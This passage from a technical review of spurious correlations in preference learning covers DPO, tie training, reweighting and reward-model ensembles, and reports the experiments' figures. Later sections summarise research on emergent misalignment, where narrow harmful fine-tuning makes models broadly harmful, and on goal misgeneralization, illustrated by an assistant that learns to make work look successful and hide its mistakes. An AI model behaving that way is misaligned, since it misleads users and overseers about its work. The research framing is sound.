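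$$d\,\big(2\sigma(\theta^{\dagger\top} d) - 1\big) \;\approx\; \tfrac12\, d\, d^\top \theta^\dagger$$

at small margins. Reversing the sign of $d$ doesn't change $d\,d^\top$, so averaging over all pairs gives $\mu \approx \tfrac12\,\Sigma\,\theta^\dagger$. The condition for the optimum becomes $\Sigma w = \Sigma\,\theta^\dagger/\beta$. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the only solution is $w = \theta^\dagger/\beta$, which has a spurious weight of zero. The middle row of the table is such a case, with true weights of 0.5 for quality and 0 for length.

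Only the approximation requires small margins. With unlimited data, the full logistic loss is lowest when the policy predicts the judges' true probabilities, which it does exactly at $w = \theta^\dagger/\beta$.

The formula for the optimum is correct, and Moya and colleagues point out that it doesn't assume Bradley–Terry judges. But the word "generically" obscures an important exception, the standard model of preference data with judges who care only about the intended features. So a correlation between length and quality is not enough to make an ideal DPO run reward length.

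### What breaks the cancellation

The simplest reason for a policy to learn a spurious feature is that the judges care about it. If their true weights are 0.5 for quality and 0.1 for length, the policy learns those weights. In the paper's main linear experiments, the simulated judges' choices depended on the full feature difference, including its spurious part, so the policy's spurious weights accurately estimated what the judges wanted.

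Cancellation also fails if the model measures quality imperfectly. Suppose quality differences have a variance of 1, the model's own estimate of them has an error with the same variance, and length tracks quality with an error variance of only 0.25. The best estimate of the quality difference is then

$$\frac{(\text{model's estimate}) + 4\,(\text{length difference})}{6}.$$

The judges ignore length, but the optimal policy gives it four times the weight it gives the direct estimate, because length is the better measure of quality. If the correlation between length and quality reverses, this policy on average ranks worse responses above better ones.

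In a similar neural-network experiment by Moya and colleagues, ten causal features each measured a response's quality with noise of 1.0, so their average had an error of about 0.32, while a spurious shortcut had noise of only 0.15. When the researchers reversed the spurious correlations in the test data, the network ranked about 25% of pairs correctly, and this hardly changed as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

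A third possibility is that two features never vary separately. $\Sigma$ is then not invertible, and many weight vectors are optimal. In another experiment in the paper, one causal feature and the spurious feature always changed together by the same amount. Their true weights were 0.1 and 0, but the comparisons determine only their sum. Gradient descent from zero would give each a weight of 0.05. As in the example of accuracy and politeness, more of the same pairs would not correct this.

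*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) lists conditions under which preference data identify the causes of people's choices. The features must capture everything that affects the reward, and every combination of features must be possible. Some combinations, such as complete but concise answers, may be too rare to show which of the two properties judges value.

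There must also be no hidden factor that influences both the responses people see and the ones they prefer. This condition often fails when users write their own prompts. For example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and may like jargon more than other users do. A reward model trained without information about who is judging can learn to score jargon higher for all users.

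### Limited data and short runs

Even when the optimum ignores length, a real run may not. With a finite dataset, chance gives length some weight. In the two-feature example with $\beta = 1$, the standard error of the length weight is about

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{n(1-\rho^2)}}$$

for $n$ pairs. With 1,000 pairs, this is 0.11 at $\rho = 0.8$ and 0.45 at $\rho = 0.99$, nearly as large as the true quality weight of 0.5. More data do help in this case. At $\rho = 0.99$, 100,000 pairs reduce the standard error to 0.045.

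Short training has a similar effect. The first gradient step follows $\mu$, which is $(0.25, 0.20)$ in the middle row of the table, so it gives length 80% as much weight as quality. With a step size of 0.1, the length weight rises to about 0.17 after 55 steps and takes about 640 steps to fall to 0.01. It falls slowly because quality and length rarely differ much, so the data contain little information about which one matters.

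Moya and colleagues saw this pattern in a simulation whose judges used only causal features. The spurious weights overshot and then drifted down, but after 15,000 steps they were still above the predicted values. They attribute the gap to margins too large for the approximation. Slow convergence may also have contributed. With features like those in the example, 39% of the slowest-shrinking part of the error would remain after that many steps at the run's step size of 0.005 and $\beta$ of 0.5.

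Another result, from a linear experiment with up to 50,000 pairs, is harder to explain. The labels depended only on causal features, yet accuracy stayed just below chance on data where the spurious features changed sign. The researchers limited the size of the weights, which can leave some weight on correlated features. But if all the features had the same scale, accuracy would still be above chance, and the paper gives no other explanation.

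### The error that more data cannot remove

Let $P$ be the distribution of pairs in training and $Q$ the distribution in deployment. Let $J_Q(\theta)$ be the negative of the expected DPO loss on $Q$, so that higher is better. Moya and colleagues split the shortfall of a trained policy $\hat\theta$ into two parts:

$$J_Q(\theta_Q) - J_Q(\hat\theta) = \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_Q) - J_Q(\theta_P)}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_P) - J_Q(\hat\theta)}_{\text{estimation}} .$$

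Here $\theta_P$ and $\theta_Q$ are the best parameters for the two distributions. The estimation part provably shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, apart from a small effect of regularization. The shift part doesn't depend on the number of training pairs.

In the last row of the table, quality and length each contribute 0.07 to the average margin. If longer responses become worse by as much as they used to be better, length contributes -0.07 and the average margin falls to zero. Relying on length does no harm as long as the relation between length and quality stays the same.

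The shift part can also be zero when judges follow Bradley–Terry on causal features that the model measures accurately, because $\theta_P$ and $\theta_Q$ then both equal the true solution. Chen and colleagues found that sampling frequencies don't affect DPO's optimum under this same condition.

### Choosing between hotels

Moya and colleagues also trained a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to choose the better of two hotels for a user. Price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities determined each hotel's true value. The descriptions also gave spurious details, such as the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby. In training, these had a correlation of 0.99 with true value. The model learned from 5,000 pairs for one epoch, using DPO with LoRA. This run was the baseline for the paper's remedy, tie training, which adds equally good responses with random labels.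 The baseline's accuracy was:

| Relation between spurious details and value | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92.25% |
| None | 74.00% |
| Reversed | 64.20% |

The better hotel won every training comparison, so a model that weighted the causal attributes correctly could have fitted every pair without using spurious details such as the street number. The trained model had not learned this rule, since it was wrong about 8% of the time even on familiar data. The model was small and its training run was short, so using the spurious details probably did improve its fit. The result therefore reflects limited training as well as the data.

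The model still chose correctly in most of the reversed cases, whereas one that used only the spurious details would have been wrong nearly every time. It had learned to use both kinds of feature. The experiment doesn't show whether more ordinary pairs would have helped, because the researchers did not vary their number.

### Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO

Training methods differ in how they respond to spurious features, but none is consistently better. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from responses labelled good or bad). The study used Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and nine datasets covering mathematics, questions about documents, and instructions with constraints. It trained 162 models,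 each on data in which a spurious pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the examples.

Some datasets added a useless cue to the preferred responses, such as a date in every correct answer. Others restricted the examples, for instance to mathematics problems whose answers lay between 1 and 5. The researchers then measured accuracy on a wider range of problems:

- On most of the document tasks, supervised fine-tuning did best, with accuracies of about 40% to 48% against 30% to 34% for DPO and KTO.
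- In mathematics, DPO and KTO did better at both levels of contamination, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly when the level increased to 90%.
- Accuracy fell sharply when nearly all the preferred answers to document questions were "no answer". It also fell in most settings when the preferred responses to instructions used a vocabulary of only three words.

A model can add a needless date to every answer and still be right, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't show that it ignored the cue. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the preferred responses, so it learns to imitate the date along with everything else in them. DPO learns from the contrast between the preferred and rejected responses, which includes the date. Comparing the rate of needless dates at equal accuracy would be a better test of which method favours the spurious feature.

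### Narrow data and broad misalignment

Training a model on harmful examples from a single domain, such as bad medical advice, raises a similar question. The model could learn a narrow solution, giving bad advice about medicine and behaving normally otherwise, or a broad one, giving harmful answers on many subjects. Both fit the training data, which covers only medicine.

Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data often makes it broadly misaligned, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports this in three model families and in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. A single rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough to produce it.

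The linear model suggests one way this could happen. Suppose every training example has two features, harmfulness in general and harmfulness about medicine, and only the first occurs in other subjects. If the starting model represents both equally strongly, gradient descent from zero gives them equal weight, and half of the learned margin carries over to other subjects. If it represents general harmfulness three times as strongly as medical harmfulness, 90% carries over. A solution that used only the medical feature would then need a parameter change more than three times as large as the one gradient descent finds to reach the same margin.

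*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 schedules for varying the learning rate during training, using one model and one domain. None produced better alignment on other subjects with a similar or lower training loss. This suggests that the broad solution is hard to avoid by adjusting the learning rate, but there may be a narrow solution with the same loss that none of the schedules reached.

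The broad solution doesn't affect all subjects equally. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These figures are for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where the correlation was strongest, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate.

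The form of the training data mattered as well as its content. When Li and colleagues presented the same material as code instead of advice, misalignment was 52.5% lower on average. They also compared the internal directions that separated misaligned from normal behaviour. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those for bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly perpendicular, at −0.04. Different datasets can therefore produce misalignment on many subjects through different changes to the model.

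*Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* likewise found that misalignment spreads more easily between prompts with a similar functional structure. Response length can matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this effect disappeared once the researchers made the good and bad responses similar in length.

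These experiments, which all used supervised fine-tuning, show that a model can generalize harmful behaviour well beyond its training data. Models trained with DPO might generalize differently, because a preference pair also contains a rejected response to the same prompt, which changes the features the model learns from.

### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization is a more specific failure than learning a spurious feature. A model misgeneralizes its goal if it remains capable in new situations but pursues something other than what its developers intended, even though the training signal was correct. For example, an assistant might learn to make its work look successful rather than to succeed. Both goals lead to the same behaviour as long as doing the work well is the best way to look successful, but not once the assistant can hide its mistakes.

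If judges reward answers for being long, the training signal is wrong. Researchers call this reward misspecification, and a model that learns to write long answers has generalized correctly from a faulty signal. Goal misgeneralization is a better term when the judges ignore length but the model uses it anyway, either because the data don't distinguish length from quality or because length is easier to measure.

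The hotel experiment meets part of the definition, because its labels were correct and the model's accuracy fell by 28 percentage points when the spurious correlation reversed. But giving some weight to lobby size falls short of pursuing large lobbies as a goal, and the model still chose the better hotel in most reversed cases. The ship-dispatching models of Baines and colleagues fit the definition better, because they usually pursued a single motive, either the charter or profit, when the two conflicted.

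## Can the selection be steered?

In the example of accuracy and politeness, one training pair required $x + 2y = 5$, and gradient descent from zero reached the weights $(1, 2)$. Suppose the developer adds a second pair, whose responses are equally accurate but differ by one point in politeness, and sets the target margin to zero. This adds the equation $y = 0$, so the only solution left is $(5, 0)$, which gives politeness no weight.

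Developers can steer training by adding, removing or reweighting preference pairs. They can also change the loss, or train several models and combine them.

### Adding ties

A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in spurious features. DPO needs a winner for every pair, so in tie training Moya and colleagues choose it at random. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss on a tie with margin $m$ is

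$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big] \;\approx\; \log 2 + \frac{m^2}{8},$$

which is lowest at a margin of zero. Since only spurious features differ within a tie, ties work like a squared penalty on the spurious weights alone.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the training data. Let $v_0$ be the average squared difference in each spurious feature in ordinary pairs, and $v_{\text{tie}}$ the same average in ties. If the spurious features are uncorrelated with one another and margins are small, tie training multiplies the size of the spurious weights by at most

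$$\frac{\alpha v_0}{\alpha v_0 + (1-\alpha)\,v_{\text{tie}}}.$$

With 30% ties, this factor is 0.70 if spurious features vary as much in ties as in ordinary pairs, and 0.32 if their average squared difference is five times as large in ties. The actual reduction can be greater. In the last row of the previous section's quality-and-length table, both weights were 0.28. Adding 30% ties with $v_{\text{tie}} = v_0 = 1$ lowers the length weight to 0.13 and raises the quality weight to 0.40, because less of quality's effect is attributed to length.

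In the hotel experiment, Moya and colleagues built ties from hotels of nearly equal value. They gave one hotel the most attractive spurious details and the other the least attractive, again at random. With ties making up 30% of the data, the model's accuracy was:

| Relation between spurious details and value | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92.25% | 92.40% |
| None | 74.00% | 82.85% |
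| Reversed | 64.20% | 86.70% |

A small share of ties produced much of this effect. In a separate test with five random seeds, accuracy under the reversed correlation rose by 11 points when ties made up 10% of the data and by 22 points when they made up half.

The model with ties did better when the details were reversed than when they were unrelated to value, so it probably still used the details. If a model gives value a weight of 1 and the details a weight of 0.5, exactly reversed details halve every margin but never change its sign. Random details can outweigh a small difference in value.

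### Choosing the most useful ties

A tie has no effect if the model already gives both responses the same reward. The tie's gradient for a feature difference $d$ is $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\tanh(m/2)\,d$, which is zero at $m = 0$. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues therefore first train a model on the ordinary pairs and use it to choose ties from a larger pool.

The more exact method estimates how much adding each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features after the other weights have readjusted. This requires gradients and the curvature of the loss. The other method, which takes less compute, ranks ties by the absolute value of their margin $m$. If the ties' feature differences follow a suitable normal distribution, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, so a tie with a margin of 4 should help about eight times as much as one with a margin of 1.

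The researchers tested both methods with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on two tasks, each with 5,000 ordinary pairs and 2,000 candidate ties. One was a new version of the hotel task. The other used real pairs of safe and unsafe responses with emojis added, usually more of them in the safe response. With 500 ties and the correlation reversed, accuracy on hotels was 92.1% with ties chosen by margin, 74.6% with ties chosen at random, and 30.5% without ties. On the emoji task, accuracy was 68.4% with ties chosen by margin and 59.3% with random ones. Choosing by margin, which takes less compute, did about as well as the influence estimate on hotels and better on emojis.

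In the emoji task, using all 2,000 ties lowered accuracy on data like the training data from 96.1% to 92.6%. The small model probably couldn't always tell which response was safe, so counting emojis had helped it.

The starting point also mattered. The researchers trained a new model on the ordinary pairs and ties together, and also tried continuing from the model already trained on ordinary pairs. With the full pool of hotel ties, accuracy under reversal was 95.3% for the new model and 80.2% for the continued one. They also measured the average squared margin on held-out ties, which is zero for a model that ignores the spurious details. It was 27.4 before any tie training, 0.5 in the new model and 32.8 in the continued one. Continued training made the model more accurate but did not make it less sensitive to the spurious details.

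These accuracies measure how the model ranks responses it is given, not what it writes. The two responses in a tie are often nearly identical, and training on similar responses can cause likelihood displacement. Random labels should cancel much of this effect on average, but the experiments didn't test this.

### Removing pairs that cause displacement

To fix the safety training that had reduced refusals, Razin and colleagues filtered its preference pairs by CHES score, which measures how similar a pair's responses are in the model's hidden states. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized scores. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised term to the loss on the full dataset did.

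The method needs only one forward pass over the data, and the developer doesn't have to know which bad responses would gain probability. But it discards most of the labels. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but when more were kept, refusals fell again. Many of the discarded pairs contained two refusals or two non-refusals, so a developer who wanted to teach the model which refusals are better would lose the relevant data.

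### Reweighting pairs

Developers can also keep every pair and change how much each one counts. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, did this for a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B. They first trained it normally and sampled many parameter settings near the trained ones. For each training pair $i$ and each part of a benchmark, they then estimated the susceptibility

$$\chi_i = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi,\; \ell_i - L\big),$$

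where $\phi$ is the loss on that part of the benchmark, $\ell_i$ the loss on the pair and $L$ the average training loss. The covariance is over the sampled settings. If $\phi$ tends to be low when the pair's loss is low relative to the average, $\chi_i$ is negative, and giving the pair more weight should lower $\phi$. The researchers chose the changes they wanted in the benchmark losses, solved for pair weights that should produce them, and trained again from the beginning.

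Their benchmark, RM-Bench, has correct and incorrect responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct response has the richer style in the Easy part, the same style in the Normal part and the plainer style in the Hard part. One set of weights aimed at worse results on Easy and better ones on Hard. Another used separate targets for five subject categories. The accuracies, averaged over five seeds, were:

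| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Targets by difficulty | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Targets by difficulty and subject | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

A model that ignored style should do about equally well on all three parts. The first set of weights narrowed the gap between Easy and Hard from 45 points to 17, so the model relied much less on style. But accuracy on the Normal part fell slightly, so the model didn't get better at judging content. The gains on Hard are also weaker evidence than they look because the targets came from RM-Bench itself. On RewardBench 2, which wasn't used to set the targets, both reweighted models did worse than the original.

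Without being recomputed, the weights also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly in a Llama model. They therefore seem to reflect the data as well as the model that produced them. The first reweighted model had become much worse on safety prompts that it should answer rather than refuse. Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, Wang and colleagues could trace most of this decline to a small class of training pairs, which they confirmed with an ablation.

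An earlier experiment in *Patterning* (2026) comes closer to a choice between equally good solutions. A small model learned to check whether parentheses were balanced, and two different algorithms fit its training data. Reweighting selected examples changed how often training produced each algorithm.

How long the effect of reweighting lasts depends on the loss. If the short-winner pair among the ten quality-and-length pairs counts nine times as much as each of the others, the first step points along $(1, 0.75)$ instead of $(1, 1.75)$ and correctly ranks the new pair $(1, -0.8)$. The length weight settles at about 0.55 instead of 1.43. But the max-margin direction is still $(1, 0)$, because a fixed factor of nine eventually becomes negligible compared with the exponential differences between the pairs' gradients. In separable data, reweighting therefore changes a short run much more than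 the limit. Adding a tie, a pair that differs only in length and appears with both labels, has a more lasting effect. As the gradients from the ordinary pairs shrink, the tie pulls the length weight back to zero.

### Adding a supervised term

The DPO loss is the same for the A-heavy and C-heavy policies in the three-response example, because both make A 100 times as likely as B. Adding a multiple of the supervised fine-tuning loss, $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, makes the total lower for the A-heavy policy. The supervised loss is 0.22 for the A-heavy policy, which gives A a probability of 0.80, and 4.61 for the C-heavy policy, which gives A a probability of 0.01.

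The supervised term also keeps raising the preferred response's probability when the DPO gradient has become small. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, it prevented the fall in refusals, though filtering worked better. However, it favours the recorded response over every alternative, so it moves probability away from C even if C is an excellent answer. If preferred responses tend to be long, it also trains the model to write long responses.

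### Distilling a reward model

Fisch and colleagues replace the preference labels with scores from an explicit reward model $r$. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt, their distillation loss is

$$\Big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta\log\frac{\rho_\theta(x,y_1)}{\rho_\theta(x,y_2)}\Big)^2 .$$

As with IPO, each pair has a finite target, so the parameters don't have to grow forever. The target now depends on how much higher the reward model scores one response than the other.

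Distillation on A and B alone still does not determine C's probability. But developers can also include pairs containing C, because the loss needs no human labels. If the reward model scores A, B and C at 0.461, 0 and 0.39, with $\beta = 0.1$, the only policy with zero loss is the A-heavy one. Fisch and colleagues proved that when the pairs cover every possible response, minimizing this loss gives the same policy as reinforcement learning on the same reward. The choice among policies then depends on how the reward model extrapolates.

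To guard against a bad reward model, they also use several. In each batch, the policy learns from whichever reward model is closest to its own implicit reward. A second penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's, so it is large when training makes previously common responses rare. The penalty is 1.3 for the A-heavy policy and 4.5 for the C-heavy one. Among all policies that make A 100 times as likely as B, the penalty is smallest for the one that leaves C at its reference probability of 0.2.

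They tested these methods on the summary datasets described earlier, in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. For the version with several reward models, they trained five on subsets with different length biases. They evaluated the results with the same reward model they had used to label all the summary pairs. When longer summaries won at most half the time, every distillation method beat DPO and IPO, and the version with five reward models generally did best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model did best.

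The five reward models helped because their biases differed. When the policy's training data favoured short summaries, the closest reward model was often one trained to favour long ones. An ensemble of successive checkpoints from one reward model brought no improvement. On ordinary helpfulness data, the gain was small. The policy distilled from five reward models won 49.7% of direct comparisons with the DPO policy and lost 46.9%.

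### Penalizing shortcuts

Other methods build the desired indifference into the objective, for example by subtracting a penalty for length. At small margins, penalizing the squared reward difference between two equally good responses is equivalent to tie training.

In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) address several shortcuts together, including long answers, an agreeable tone and sycophancy. Their method, PRISM, trains the reward model to use features that stay the same under a group of changes to the response. They report higher accuracy on various unfamiliar tasks and less reliance on shortcuts in policies trained with the resulting reward models.

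### Averaging several reward models

If training could have produced many reward models that fit equally well, a developer can train several and average their scores. Suppose each model's error on a response has variance $v$ and the errors of any two models have correlation $c$. The average of $k$ models then has an error variance of

$$v\Big(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\Big).$$

With five models, averaging removes 40% of the variance if $c = 0.5$ but only 16% if $c = 0.8$. Adding more models can't reduce the variance below $cv$.

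This explains why the pretraining seed matters. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with different pretraining seeds agreed less than those that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, so we would expect their errors to be less correlated. They built ensembles of five reward models of each kind and used them to pick the best of many sampled summaries. With the largest models, the summaries picked by ensembles across pretraining seeds beat the fine-tuned policy's ordinary summaries 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles across fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for single reward models. These comparisons were judged by a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may share some of the other models' errors.

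Each reward model's scores for a prompt contain an arbitrary constant, so the scores have to be made comparable before they are combined. Otherwise, the median or minimum of several models' scores is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores toward zero. Simple averaging then did about as well as more cautious rules, such as subtracting the standard deviation.

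In reinforcement learning, the larger judge's score sometimes fell while the training reward kept rising. This happened most often with single reward models. With ensembles whose members came from different pretraining seeds, it happened only when the members were the smallest size. A separate judge not trained on the preference data detected more of these failures.

Averaging can't remove errors that all the members share. Two reward models might start at $(0.4, -0.2)$ and $(-0.4, 0.2)$ and learn from the pair with $x + 2y = 5$. They end at $(1.4, 1.8)$ and $(0.6, 2.2)$. When one response is a point more accurate and a point less polite than the other, its margins are −0.4 and −1.6. Both models, and their average, score the more polite response higher. The ensemble reduces the effect of the random start but keeps the bias toward whichever feature differs most in the data.

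Eisenstein and colleagues observed the same with real reward models. Policies trained with the helpfulness ensemble still tended to answer in lists, as described earlier. Policies trained with the summarization ensemble wrote summaries twice as long as before and copied much longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Disagreement among the ensemble members did not reveal these problems, because ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy into those regions, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

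### Which remedies require knowing the spurious feature?

| Remedy | Must the developer know the feature? | Test data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie training | Yes, as tested | Synthetic | Building ties |
| Selective ties | Yes | Synthetic hotels; real responses with inserted emojis | A first training run |
| CHES filtering | No | Models' own responses to unsafe prompts | Discards at least 85% of pairs |
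| Reweighting | Needs a benchmark that exposes it | Real preference pairs | Sampling parameters, then retraining |
| Supervised term | No | Same as CHES filtering | Favours the recorded response |
| Distillation from several reward models | Yes, for the version tested on biased data | Real summaries with a simulated length bias | Training the reward models |
| Ensembles across pretraining seeds | No | Human preferences | Pretraining several models |

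The largest improvements came from experiments where the researchers had created the spurious feature themselves, so they could build exact ties and reverse the correlation at will. Both are harder with natural preference data. For example, a shorter version of an answer may leave out something useful, and training on the two versions as a tie would then teach the model to ignore a real difference in quality.

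The remedies that don't require naming a feature solve narrower problems. CHES filtering and the supervised term limit where probability can move, but neither provides information about whether quality or length made a response better. Ensembles reduce only the errors that vary between their members.

Moya and colleagues describe a method called RRM that makes ties without naming a feature. It treats two responses written for other prompts as equally good answers to the current one. These responses differ in content as well as style, so the theory of tie training doesn't cover them. Moya and colleagues leave testing selection among such ties to future work.
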